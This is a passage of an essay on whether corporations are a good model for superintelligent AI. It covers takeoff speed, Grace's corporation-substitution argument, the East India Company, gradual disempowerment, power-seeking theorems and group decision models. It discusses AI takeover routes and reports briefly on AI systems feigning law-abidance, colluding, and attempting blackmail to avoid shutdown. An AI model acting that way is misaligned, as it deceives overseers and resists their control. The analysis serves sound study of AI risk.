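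The software engineer and novelist Ramez Naam made a similar case about Intel in a 2010 essay, which Vinding (2020) quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Intel uses computers to design its chips. Faster chips give it more powerful computers, which run better simulations and take over more of the design work, helping Intel make still faster chips. This loop changed the world but did not lead to runaway growth. Naam wrote that Google's percentage growth in revenue, staff and servers slowed as the company grew, and that the same was true of Intel and most large technology companies. He concluded that negative feedback usually slows positive feedback.

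Revenue is a weak measure of self-improvement, though. Once a company has sold to most of its possible customers, its revenue will grow more slowly even if its products are improving as fast as ever.

Yudkowsky had already considered the chipmaker argument in the 2008 debate. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* he proposed a thought experiment to find out how strong the loop is. He asked how much the next generation of chips would be delayed if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much sooner it would arrive if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that they could use the speed but not study the design. If the answer in both cases is "not much", most of the progress comes from the engineers, and faster chips do not make them any cleverer. Yudkowsky said that he did not work at Intel and could not answer the questions.

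Vinding, a writer on ethics and the future, doubts that human engineers are the main bottleneck. He argues that even if a million times as many agents suddenly began writing better software, they would soon run short of hardware and energy, and speeding up AI would then mean speeding up the whole economy. Chollet reasons similarly in the AI Podcast interview *François Chollet*. He accepts that recursive self-improvement is real but says it is typically not explosive, because improving one part of a system turns another part into the bottleneck.

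Bottlenecks limit growth without necessarily making it slow. If human thought took up nine tenths of the time needed to develop a new chip, and AI reduced that to almost nothing, each generation would take about a tenth as long, and ten years of progress would fit into about one. In the debate *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, Naam objected that making a machine twice as smart as a human would not let it become infinitely smart. The journalist George Dvorsky replied that nobody was claiming it would, and that a fairly quick rise to a very high level would be enough to cause trouble.

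### Gradual progress and a single winner

These arguments bear on two different conclusions, that AI will improve gradually and that no single project will pull far ahead of the rest. Yudkowsky noticed during the debate that most of his critics rejected a "fast" takeoff, meaning one lasting weeks or hours, while Hanson rejected a "local" one.

Hanson does expect very fast growth at some point. In a 2023 restatement of his views, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he wrote that the world economy now doubles about every fifteen years but would probably go through a transition in the next few centuries. The transition would take roughly a decade, after which the economy might double every few months or faster. He noted that growth rates have been fairly steady because single innovations are typically tiny compared to the world economy.

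Gradual progress can still produce a single winner. If two equally capable projects improve steadily, one by 10% a month and the other by 5%, the first will be about sixteen times as capable as the second after five years. Conversely, a sudden breakthrough produces no lasting winner if everyone can copy it within weeks.

Hanson used the example of firms competing to make the next lawnmower or mobile phone to explain when the best firm's lead grows or shrinks. It grows if earlier successes help the firm to win again, or if quality depends on a few crucial choices. It shrinks if information leaks, or if firms share technical standards or buy parts from each other. Hanson believed that leaks had become more important over time. The form of life that now covers the Earth seems to have eliminated every trace of any other, but farming and industry produced much smaller differences between winners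 and losers.

Yudkowsky agreed with the list and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its own improvement. He thought recursivity and the advantage from earlier successes together explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not. Hanson did not see why AI systems should gain more from past successes than human teams of toolmakers do.

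Cities are a poor guide on this question because their innovations are hard to keep secret. Anyone can visit New York and study its subway. An AI company can publish its methods, but it can also keep its best system on its own computers and use it to build the next one, which is much closer to the UberTool plan.

### Few large insights or many small ones

Yudkowsky complained in an interview that Hanson's theory might never face a test before the world ended. Hanson responded in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* by describing evidence that could change his mind. Important papers are cited more than minor ones, so if progress in machine learning were unusually lumpy, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that by this measure academic progress was not lumpy in any field. Citations are an imperfect guide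 because they measure the attention a paper received, not how much it improved the technology. They also miss work that companies keep secret.

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (2019) repeats Hanson's view that a sudden local takeoff is unlikely because innovation rarely comes in such large lumps. He compares this view about innovations with an argument about tasks by Eric Drexler, who studies future technologies. Drexler thinks powerful AI will be safer if it consists of many narrow services, often from separate firms, because a service with a narrow task has little reason to take over the world to complete it.

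Hanson told AI Impacts during this period that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps several. In early 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, many experts suddenly began to predict that an intelligence explosion was imminent. Hanson could still be right that progress consists mostly of small steps even if he was wrong about the date, but the steps have clearly been coming much faster than he expected.

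Before that change of mood, 80,000 Hours had described AI as getting "a bit more useful every month for years". Its later review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, discusses a jump in capabilities that then flattened out, a mathematical breakthrough by OpenAI, and the possibility that AI has started to build itself. Overall, AI has improved steadily, though somewhat unevenly.

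A 2008 exchange between Hanson and Yudkowsky helps in judging where the improvement came from. Hanson admired Cyc, a project in which Douglas Lenat's team had spent years entering common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand. Lenat believed the main obstacle to AI was a lack of knowledge, and that clever design could achieve only so much without it. Hanson noted that if Lenat was right, it was less plausible that a better design would cause a sudden takeoff. Yudkowsky called the knowledge in Cyc almost entirely fake, and said he would not fear the program even if a million programmers were working on it.

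Both were partly right. Today's language models need an enormous amount of content, as Lenat and Hanson thought, but they absorb it through a general method of learning, without anyone typing in the facts one by one. Econlib's *Learning the Bitter Lesson in 2026* attributes much of the recent progress to a third factor, money. (The "bitter lesson" is the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to beat systems built on human expertise.) The article compares the spending on AI to the Manhattan Project, which people doubted because it seemed too expensive.

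If computing power matters this much, Hanson was right to doubt that a small team with a few million dollars could advance faster than the rest of the world. The case is weaker against a very large company, which can afford the computers and can also pay people, or use AI systems, to find the thousands of small improvements.

Some researchers still expect a small team to make a sudden, large advance in AI. Steven Byrnes argues for this in *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), partly by citing the human cortex as proof that a compact, efficient learning system is possible. One reader objected that such arguments soon depend on which assumptions people start from. The history of innovation supports Hanson's assumption that the next advance will be small, but all of that innovation came from human brains, and Byrnes is predicting what will happen when someone builds a different kind of mind.

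## The argument that the case for AI catastrophe would condemn corporations too

Hanson used firms to dispute one part of the case for AI catastrophe, the speed at which an AI system could improve. Katja Grace, of AI Impacts, used corporations to test the whole case. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she reduced it to three premises ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster):

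1. Superhuman AI systems will probably be goal-directed. People will pay for systems that pursue objectives, and training may also produce them when nobody meant it to.
2. Their goals will probably be so bad that achieving them would leave a future worth about as much to people as an empty universe. Nobody knows how to write down everything humans value, or how to make sure that a trained system has the goal its designers intended.
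3. The systems likely to exist could take control of the future from people, either rapidly or by gradually gathering power and resources.

If all three are true, the future will very likely be bad. Grace then replaced "AI system" with "corporation". Corporations are goal-directed, because owners want them to achieve things. Nobody knows how to give a corporation human values either, and Grace had already used "maximize company revenue" as an example of a goal that is useful for a while and then disastrous. Corporations can do far more than any individual, and they gather power and resources. It should follow that corporations will very likely make the future bad.

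Grace thinks this version points to real problems with corporations, but people do not generally expect those problems to end humanity. She admits that a few details do not carry over (for example, corporations do not come out of machine learning), but she does not think the argument depends on them.

### What the substitution can show

Suppose someone says a new medicine must be safe because it comes from a plant, and a friend replies that hemlock is a plant. The reply shows that coming from a plant is not enough to make something safe, but it does not show that the medicine is poisonous or what else one would need to know about it.

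Grace's substitution works in the same way. If the premises are true of corporations but the conclusion is false, the argument is incomplete. If the conclusion is false because one of the premises is false of corporations, anyone making the argument has to explain why that premise is true of AI. The substitution cannot identify the gap or show that AI is safe. Grace concluded that existential risk from AI is "a reasonable concern", though she did not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly likely.

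The test also assumes that corporations will not ruin the future, and the only evidence for this is that they have not done so yet. A few centuries without extinction count against the claim that disaster is very likely, but they do not rule out a small continuing risk. The conclusion that corporations lead to catastrophe could even be true. Corporations are building the most advanced AI, so if AI destroys humanity, a prediction made in 1600 that corporations would end in ruin will have been correct.

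### The missing premise

Grace suggests three reasons corporations might not destroy the world: they are made of humans, who can rein them in to some extent; they are not smart enough; or they are not coherent enough. She accepts that any of these might be correct, but says the case for AI catastrophe must then mention it and show that AI is different.

If the humans inside corporations make them safe, the case for AI catastrophe also needs the premise that AI systems will be able to act without many people's cooperation. AI systems now run on chips that people make, in buildings where people can cut the power. This may change as AI takes over more work, but how quickly depends on both what people allow AI to do and how intelligent it is.

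Anyone who replies that corporations are not smart enough has to specify how smart is enough. Grace was discussing systems somewhat more capable than the most capable human, and in many fields a large corporation already meets that standard. She points out that the Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann among them. Adding an AI somewhat cleverer than von Neumann would not have cut that to a few hours. The danger therefore depends on how much thinking AI systems can do in total, which is not part of the three premises.

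On coherence, Grace distinguishes a utility maximiser from what she calls a pseudo-agent. A utility maximiser always takes the action that best serves one fixed ranking of outcomes, so it has some reason to control anything that could help. A pseudo-agent pursues a goal in many situations but does not take every opportunity to advance it. For example, an AI system might plan and forecast to make Walmart profitable, as a good manager would, without ever considering a scheme to manipulate everyone's brains.

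If corporations are safe because they are pseudo-agents, the case for AI catastrophe depends on AI systems being closer to maximisers than corporations are. Grace doubts that the market will push them that far, since customers would suffer from the side effects. She notes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who promote the company's success in unforeseen ways.

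The AI safety researchers Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein replied to Grace in 2022 that a corporation has no clear way of becoming more powerful than humanity, because it has relatively few members, who only partly share its aims and lose a lot of effort to coordination. Where Grace considered "somewhat more capable" systems, they predicted that people would keep building more capable ones until some could overpower humanity. They argued that people would want to do very hard things, such as preventing all disease, and that competition would make other tasks harder. For example, a political party whose opponent uses AI to place advertisements would need better AI to win the same election.

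This reply does what Grace asked, because it adds a claim that is false of corporations and, if the reply is right, true of AI, but the argument then depends heavily on that claim. A commenter objected that the ability needed for a takeover will keep rising as people learn to control AI and use some AI systems to check others. The Spanish began their conquest of the Inca Empire with 168 soldiers carrying swords, lances and crossbows. A soldier today has far deadlier weapons but could not take over even a small city alone, because everyone else's weapons have improved too. The commenter thought much would depend on whether AI systems conspired with one another.

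Another objection to Grace is that governments are a better comparison than corporations. The most powerful AI systems are likely to pose the greatest risk, so it makes sense to compare them with the most powerful human organisations. Governments have built nuclear arsenals that many people regard as a serious danger to humanity, and have apparently come close to using them many times. Some governments have brought disaster on the people they ruled. Governments also stop corporations from acquiring nuclear weapons, which may partly explain why corporations have a better record.

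No government has ever ruled everyone or lasted forever. But if the argument is about governments, its conclusion is no longer obviously false, so the substitution is a much weaker objection to the case for AI catastrophe.

### What restrains a corporation

Corporations operate under several restraints, and some would bind a superintelligence much better than others.

A corporation that tries to dominate its industry faces rivals with comparable money, staff and lawyers. In Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra notes that the leading AI companies have also been within a few months of one another. But she warns that a lead of a few months could matter far more once AI greatly speeds up AI research. For example, a three-month lead would make a company's systems about 19% more capable than its rival's if capability doubled every year, but eight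 times as capable if it doubled every month.

Rivals would therefore restrain a superintelligence only if some of them were nearly as capable and opposed it. Cotra describes a scenario in which the AI systems running the American and Chinese militaries have different goals but cooperate to disempower both governments.

Courts can fine or dissolve a corporation because the state is stronger than the corporation and can find its assets. The state would have the same advantages over a fairly weak AI system. To enforce the law against powerful AI, however, the authorities would need powerful AI of their own that they could trust. Cotra compares this to police officers needing cars to catch criminals in cars.

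The law can punish managers and employees as well as the firm. *How to Count AIs* describes a hypothetical Wal-Mart employee who goes on a killing spree under a legal system that can punish only Wal-Mart. The company may have had no warning, but the employee knew the plan and could have chosen not to carry it out.

This seems hard to apply to software. A court cannot imprison a program, and it may be unable to tell which of many copies committed the act. The court can punish the people who built or used the AI, but they often cannot predict what it will do. Personal liability would therefore make people more careful with a superintelligence but give the superintelligence itself little reason to behave.

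Arbital's article assumes that most employees would refuse to take part in a catastrophe. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, note that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, and that those people can refuse orders. A superintelligence could give the work to copies of itself, which would probably share its goals.

Designers could try to recreate this restraint by training AI systems to obey the law rather than the company that made them, as Cotra proposes. That might stop a chief executive from misusing an AI system, but it would not help if the training failed and the system only pretended to respect the law.

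According to the Edge essay on machine overlords, the first superintelligent machines would need paying customers, as firms do. But Kulveit and colleagues point out that consumers have money to spend mainly because they can earn it by doing useful work. If AI did nearly all the work, an AI-run business's best customers might be other AI-run businesses.

The economist Henry Thompson is more optimistic about economic restraints. *Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies three ideas that help explain why powerful rulers do not take everything. Subjects can move to another ruler's territory, a ruler who takes a share of all production loses when production falls, and a borrower who wants more credit later has a reason to repay. In Thompson's model, a superintelligence that seeks wealth refrains from "full predation" under surprisingly weak conditions.

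This reasoning is most convincing for an AI that benefits from what people produce. If machines could produce more with the same land and energy, the AI would lose one of its main reasons to keep people productive. Even an AI that didn't take everything could take a great deal.

### The East India Company

The East India Company escaped most of these restraints for a long time. In 1600, Elizabeth I granted it exclusive rights to trade in the Indian Ocean region. Its charter allowed it to set up trading posts, negotiate with local rulers and defend its commercial interests, according to the political scientist Allison Stanger, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily. By 1677 it had gained the right to mint currency for the Crown. By 1765 it was collecting taxes from about 20 million people and using its own army to enforce payment. Bullas, in *Territory*, puts that army at 260,000 soldiers, twice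 the size of Britain's, but gives no source for the figure.

The royal monopoly kept out English competitors. The Company also came to get much of its income from taxes in Bengal rather than from customers, and farmers there could not choose to pay someone else. According to Talking Points Memo, those taxes could pay for the conquests that followed. Personal liability did little to restrain Robert Clive, the employee who led the takeover of Bengal. When he saw that the takeover was about to succeed, he told his agents in Britain to buy as much Company stock as they could.

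The Company lost its power after the Indian Rebellion of 1857, which began as a mutiny among its Indian soldiers. The historian William Dalrymple, quoted by Common Dreams, says the British government feared it would lose the empire's most valuable colony because of the Company's greed. The government disbanded the Company's navy, transferred its army to the Crown and, in 1858, nationalised its Indian possessions. The Company closed less than two decades later, when its charter expired.

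This history makes the corporate version of Grace's argument look less absurd. A corporation did take control of the future of the people of Bengal, and it ruled them for more than ninety years. Two of the usual restraints eventually worked, when some of the Company's soldiers refused to keep serving it and a stronger state took away its powers.

A company with a superintelligence might face neither, because its soldiers could be machines and the state might rely on the same company for its defence. Cotra warns that if the police and the military used an AI system secretly loyal to the company's chief executive, the government would in effect be run by double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop advanced weapons.

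Cotra therefore suggests requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, and having a third party check that they do. This would prevent a monopoly like the Company's, but it would also give more people access to any dangerous abilities the model has.

### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues explain how corporations and governments could become dangerous without any AI system seizing power. They argue that institutions serve people partly because people influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because institutions need human work and thought. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there. In the United States, pay for labour has made up around 60% of the economy for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70%. States that wanted skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to educate people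 and extend their rights.

Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear to "rentier states", which get much of their revenue from oil or similar sources rather than from taxes on their citizens. Such governments can more easily ignore what citizens want. If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, every government might be in that position. The comparison is suggestive, but oil does not have this effect everywhere. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one.

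Competition drives the process, because a firm whose managers review every decision will lose business to one that lets faster AI systems decide. Managers who dislike the change may still have to go along with it. This could happen even if each AI system does exactly what its users ask. Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people remain comfortable but lose their influence over the economy, and a worse one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities.

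If this is right, Grace's corporate version of the argument is false only as long as corporations are made of humans, which they may not always be. A corporation that had replaced its staff, managers and customers with AI would no longer have the human involvement that made it safe.

One remedy is for governments to tax AI profits and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues reply that citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches* calls this kind of answer a shell game, because people expect the state to control the economy, or culture to influence the state, without noticing that all three are coming to rely less on people at the same time.

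The change might begin before AI can replace people entirely. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, predicts that human workers will first compete against teams of humans and AI. Such a team could win because it is more efficient, even if its work reflects human values less well than the work of people without AI. Humans in a firm are therefore a weaker safeguard if they mostly approve what an AI suggests.

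*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises these scenarios for all assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stopped while firms and governments still needed many people, those people would keep much of their bargaining power. The recent pace of AI progress makes a halt look less likely, but whether firms replace people also depends on wages, laws and customers' preferences.

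### Giving AI agents something to lose

*How to Count AIs* proposes a corporation for AI agents, the A-corp, to recreate some of the restraints on ordinary firms. Humans would own each A-corp and AI agents would run it. Each legal action an A-corp took would need a secure digital certificate, which the AI manager could give other agents limited permission to use. A court could therefore trace a crime to a particular A-corp and its human owners before confiscating anything.

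The proposal relies on the fact that almost any long-term goal requires resources. An AI manager would have a reason to obey the law even if it did not respect it, because a large fine would leave less money for its goals. It would also have a reason to share control only with agents that had the same goals, since others might waste or steal the assets. A-corps that shared control with the wrong agents would run out of money. The survivors should therefore behave like single agents with stable goals, and the law could deter them.

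Deterrence works only when the agent expects to lose more than it gains. Suppose an A-corp with $10 million considers a fraud that would bring in $1 million. If there is a 50% chance that a court will take everything, the expected loss is about $5 million and the fraud is not worthwhile. But if a crime would make the A-corp powerful enough to ignore courts, the threat of a fine would do little to deter it. *How to Count AIs* answers that other A-corps, which profit from trade and order, would have reason to help stop such an A-corp. That may work against an A-corp of ordinary strength, but less well against one far more capable than the rest.

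One reason Grace gave for thinking AI systems might not accumulate power is that they do not own property or earn wages. A-corps would remove that obstacle. *How to Count AIs* replies that people could still tax A-corps and vote to restrict them. Kulveit and colleagues' account of rentier states gives a reason to doubt that votes would have as much influence once most tax revenue came from machines.

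### Whether most goals lead to seeking power

The belief that almost any goal requires resources also supports Grace's second premise, that the goals of AI systems will probably be disastrous. This belief is part of the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue some of the same things, such as survival, money and power, because these are useful for so many goals. If the thesis is true, even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal might try to take power from people.

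In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) argues that the instrumental convergence thesis combines claims of very different strength. Power would help agents achieve many goals, but that does not mean they will pursue it, because agents usually care about several things. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he were sure of getting away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. The case for catastrophe depends on the still stronger claim that many agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

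Thorstad doubts that mistakes in training will produce AI systems so indifferent to people. He told GPT-4o to imagine being superintelligent, with the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This shows a language model can understand what people mean by such a goal, but an answer in a chat is weak evidence about what a system will do with power. *How to Count AIs* cites experiments in which AI systems attempted blackmail to avoid being shut down.

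Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI will seek power. Thorstad examines a 2021 result by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who modelled an agent moving between states that give it different rewards. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while other choices lead to regions with several states. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, the highest reward will more often be in a larger region. In this sense, avoiding shutdown is the best choice under most possible sets of rewards.

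Thorstad then replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move around Dreamland but never leave. By the same counting, most sets of rewards now favour going to Dreamland, so designers could apparently make AI safe by adding enough kinds of sheep-counting. If that seems absurd, then we can't learn much about what a real agent will want by counting possible rewards. Training does not pick an agent's values at random, just as upbringing does not leave a person as likely to rob an old lady as to help her across the street.

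The philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends part of the thesis in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* He treats an agent as more powerful if it can choose from a wider range of gambles over final outcomes. On some versions of this definition, an agent with unknown goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. But it is often impossible to tell which position is more powerful.

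Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. The second lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving each of the others at about 8%. An agent that cares only about avoiding one outcome will take the first option, while an agent that cares only about getting one outcome will take the second, because 25% is better than the 11% the first would give it. So nobody can predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals.

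The uncertainty mostly disappears when an agent can get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome it wants. No other position is better for any goal, and nearly absolute power is almost as good. Tarsney concludes that such power would tempt most agents of the kind he models, unless they already expected to do very well without it or would have to sacrifice or risk too much to get it. The thesis predicts much less in a world of many strong rivals, where nobody can hope for anything close to absolute power.

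Corporations have nearly always lived in that second kind of world. A supermarket chain may lobby for favourable laws and buy up competitors, but trying to overthrow the government would be a very poor way to increase its profits. Grace says similarly that taking over the universe would help her find romance if it took no effort, but it is far too difficult to be worth considering. The good behaviour of most corporations is therefore weak evidence about an AI system that could take over easily. The East India Company began with a licence to trade, but it took the taxes of Bengal once it was able to.

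## The view that a firm is too unlike a superintelligence

Corporations may have been manageable partly because they are not very intelligent. Yudkowsky argues this in the Arbital article, and Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, makes much the same argument in a 2018 video and adds a mathematical model. Both accept that a corporation is roughly an agent and that it can reason about almost anything, since its employees can. But they think it far exceeds individual people only at work that many people can do in parallel, and that at other work it does about as well as its best member.

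### Aircraft, rockets and board games

Yudkowsky gives designing an airliner as an example of work that can be divided well among many people. Boeing can very probably design a far better one than any of its engineers could alone. Miles uses a SpaceX rocket, which requires expertise in engines, aerodynamics, structures and avionics. No individual could be so good at all of these, so the company is superhuman in breadth. But specialisation does not make any one skill superhuman, so the engine is still only as good as human engine designers can make it. Miles also warns against making too much of a single superhuman ability, since a calculator has one too.

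Playing a board game is harder to divide among employees. Yudkowsky imagines a company the size of Microsoft that had to play Go in 2010. It would probably not play much better than its strongest player, so it would lose to the world champion. It could hire the champion, but then it would play only about as well as the champion.

Something close to this experiment took place in Wuzhen, China, in 2017. Five Go world champions played as a team against the program AlphaGo, consulting each other on moves, and lost. AlphaGo also won all three of its games that week against Ke Jie, the top-ranked player. The five champions were in a light-hearted mood and may not have tried their hardest. Their defeat shows that a small team of experts could not reach AlphaGo's level, but it doesn't show how much better the team was than a single champion.

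Yudkowsky and Miles both mention a 1999 chess game in which more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries played as one team against Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated player. The team chose each move by vote. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, but computer analysis later proved that the team could still have drawn after its 50th move. He wrote that he had never put so much effort into any other game. He had also been reading the team's online discussions.

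The team did well partly because of Irina Krush, a 15-year-old adviser who kept a shared record of possible moves and the replies to them. Voters followed her advice on every move from the 10th to the 50th. Few of them could have held out for so long against Kasparov on their own, so good organisation evidently improved the crowd's play.

Other crowds have had mixed results. Michigan Public's *Team World manages a draw in marathon chess showdown* (2025) reports that about 143,000 people held Magnus Carlsen, the best player of his generation, to a draw. On the fifth move, 35% voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece. TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* reports that the blunder fell only 700 votes short of being played. Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* reports that the former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat a crowd of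 about 70,000 a year before the draw, and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian team in 2014.

None of these crowds beat its champion, which fits the claim that groups don't play strategy games much better than the best individual. But anyone could join these crowds, whereas a firm can select its members, pay them to concentrate and ignore the weak ones. The games therefore probably understate what a well-run organisation could do.

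Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee and often worse than their chief executive. He contrasts a company with its share price. Investors can rarely tell whether a large company's shares are priced too high or too low, because anyone who could would trade on it and so correct the price. But the price often drops after the company does something stupid, which suggests that outsiders saw the mistake at once. Miles similarly thinks companies outsmart their competitors because of a few unusually clever decision-makers. Neither gives data for this, and people tend to remember the critics who turned out to be right.

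### A team that keeps its best idea

Some problems call for one good idea, which a team cannot assemble from pieces, but the team can ask everyone for a suggestion and keep the best. Miles built a simple model to find out how much this helps. He assumed that the quality of a person's ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two thirds of the ideas score between 80 and 120.

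If *n* people each have one idea, the expected quality of the best is

100 + 20 × *m*(*n*)

where *m*(*n*) is the expected maximum of *n* random draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1. There is no exact formula for *m*(*n*), but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives values of 0.564 for two draws and 6.447 for ten billion. A good approximation is (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. It gives about 2.50 for 100 people and 3.24 for 1,000.

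| Team size | Expected best idea, if ideas are independent | Expected best idea, if their correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 | 108 |
| 100 | 150 | 135 |
| 1,000 | 165 | 146 |
| 10 billion | 229 | 191 |

The first 99 extra people add 50 points, but the next 900 add only 15. The gain grows roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the team's size, because *m*(*n*) is always below √(2 ln *n*) and the ratio of the two approaches 1 as teams grow.

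In the video, Miles gives lower figures, about 107 for two people, 125 for 100 and 135 for 1,000. These fit a spread of about 10 (12 for the team of two), not the 20 he states. The mistake does not affect his argument, because the returns diminish in the same way whatever the spread.

Miles calls the team of 1,000 clearly superintelligent because even on bad days it produces ideas that an individual would hardly ever have. But one average person would have an idea worth 165 about once in 1,700 attempts. The team finds rare human ideas more reliably, but Miles argues that it will never find one that no human could have.

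Real teams also do worse than the model, because people with similar training tend to have similar ideas. The size of the effect can be calculated by dividing the quality of each idea into a part the whole team shares and an individual part. If the whole team has overlooked the same fact, the shared part is low for every idea, and choosing among them will not help. The team gains only by choosing among differences in the individual part. If the correlation between ideas is ρ, the spread of that part is 20 × √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.5, the spread is about 14, so the best idea from a team of 100 has an expected quality of about 135.

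The same model can explain why firms are so good at designing aircraft. Suppose an aircraft has 100 parts, its quality is the average quality of the parts, and an engineer's luck with one part is independent of their luck with another. An engineer's good and bad ideas mostly cancel out over a whole aircraft, so the spread between whole aircraft is only 2. If 100 engineers each design an aircraft and the company builds the best one, its expected quality is about 105. If the company instead takes the best design for each part from these same 100 aircraft, the expected quality is 150, which no single engineer would reach in practice.

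This works only if the parts fit together and the company can test them separately. A game of Go also consists of many choices, but nobody can test one move on its own, because its value depends on the moves that follow. The players may not learn whether a move was good until the game is nearly over.

Miles's model also leaves out people building on each other's ideas, as Krush's helpers did. A reader of the AISafety.info article on corporations distinguished minds that merely work in parallel from minds that are organised, and saw no reason why a clever enough organisation of ordinary people could not think as deeply as a greater mind. Science gives this idea some support, since researchers who start from earlier results reach conclusions that nobody could have reached from scratch. But some person must still be able to take each step, and others must be able to follow it.

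### Recognising the best idea

The calculation so far assumes that the team always knows which of its ideas is best. If its judgement is unreliable, it loses part of the gain. Suppose the leaders score each idea, and the correlation between their scores and the true quality is *r*. The expected quality of the chosen idea is then 100 + 20 × *r* × *m*(*n*). With 100 independent ideas and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 125 instead of 150. If the scores have nothing to do with quality, the other 99 people add nothing to the expected quality.

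Kasparov's opponents lost because of this kind of failure, in which a team has the right idea but does not recognise it. On the 54th move, one of their advisers, Étienne Bacrot, recommended a move that would have kept the draw, but the voters followed Krush and chose one that allowed Kasparov to force a win.

Miles accepts that judging an idea is often easier than having it. Anyone can see that a rocket was badly designed once it has exploded. But finding the fault in the blueprints takes nearly as much skill as designing a good rocket, and finding it by letting rockets explode is expensive. He concludes that decision-makers' ability to recognise good ideas limits how clever a firm's strategies and inventions can be.

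Miles's example of an idea that people wouldn't recognize as good is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A commentator thought it was a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win. Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would have played it. Miles says that a Go-playing corporation would never make this move, because even if somebody suggested it, the people in charge would reject it.

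The estimate supports his view that recognition is the harder part. If 10,000 players had each chosen a move independently, there would have been a 63% chance that at least one of them chose move 37. That player would then have had to persuade the other 9,999. But "never" is too strong, because Lee's 78th move in the fourth game was just as improbable by Google's estimate, and he found it, trusted it enough to play it, and won the game.

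People can also learn to recognise better ideas. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) found that human Go players made markedly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. The improvement remained when the researchers left out every move that matched the AI's choice, so the players had not just memorised its answers. So the limit Miles describes can move. But the improvement came only after a machine had shown the players what they were missing, even though people had studied the game for thousands of years.

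### Throughput and latency

Miles says that whether a corporation is faster than a person depends on whether speed means throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, or latency, the time a single piece of work takes to go through it. He compares posting a disk with sending a file over a dial-up connection. A terabyte disk that takes two days to arrive has much higher throughput, since a dial-up modem would need more than four years to send the same data. But the modem has lower latency, since it can deliver a short message in seconds, while the disk takes two days to deliver anything.

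Like the disk, a corporation can answer a million letters in a week but may take the whole week to answer any one of them. If a decision needs the approval of three managers in turn, and each takes a day, it will take three days even if the company employs a thousand managers. When one employee has the authority to act alone, the company can react only as fast as that employee.

Using more people can fail to speed up even work that seems easy to divide. Suppose a company has to add up 1,000 numbers. One person needs 999 additions. Ten people can each add 100 numbers in the time of 99 additions, and one of them then needs nine more to add the ten totals, so the job takes the time of 108 additions. With 100 people, each adds only ten numbers, which takes nine additions, but one person then needs 99 more to combine the 100 totals. The job again takes the time of 108 additions, so the extra 90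 people save no time.

Better organisation helps up to a point. 500 people can finish in ten rounds if they add the numbers in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on. More people could not finish any sooner if each still adds two numbers at a time. Other work cannot be divided even this much. In a weather simulation, for instance, nobody can work out the second hour before the first.

Miles thinks corporations are controllable largely because they react slowly, so even governments are sometimes fast enough to deal with them. A superintelligent program might get through as much work as a corporation while reacting far faster than any person, and nobody has ever had to deal with a general intelligence like that.

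The limit on how fast a firm can react comes from its people, though, not from its legal or commercial form. Some trading companies buy and sell shares in far less than a second because they let software decide. Such a company reacts faster than any of its employees, but only in the narrow business they have prepared the software for.

### What an AI system might do that a firm cannot

Yudkowsky lists several ways a paperclip maximiser could differ from a corporation. He presents them as possibilities, and some are now much better supported than others.

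AI systems already have greater serial speed than people in many kinds of mental work. Language models write a page in seconds, and game-playing programs examine thousands of positions while a person considers one. AI systems still have to wait for laboratory experiments, deliveries and replies from people, so they do not speed up every project by the same proportion.

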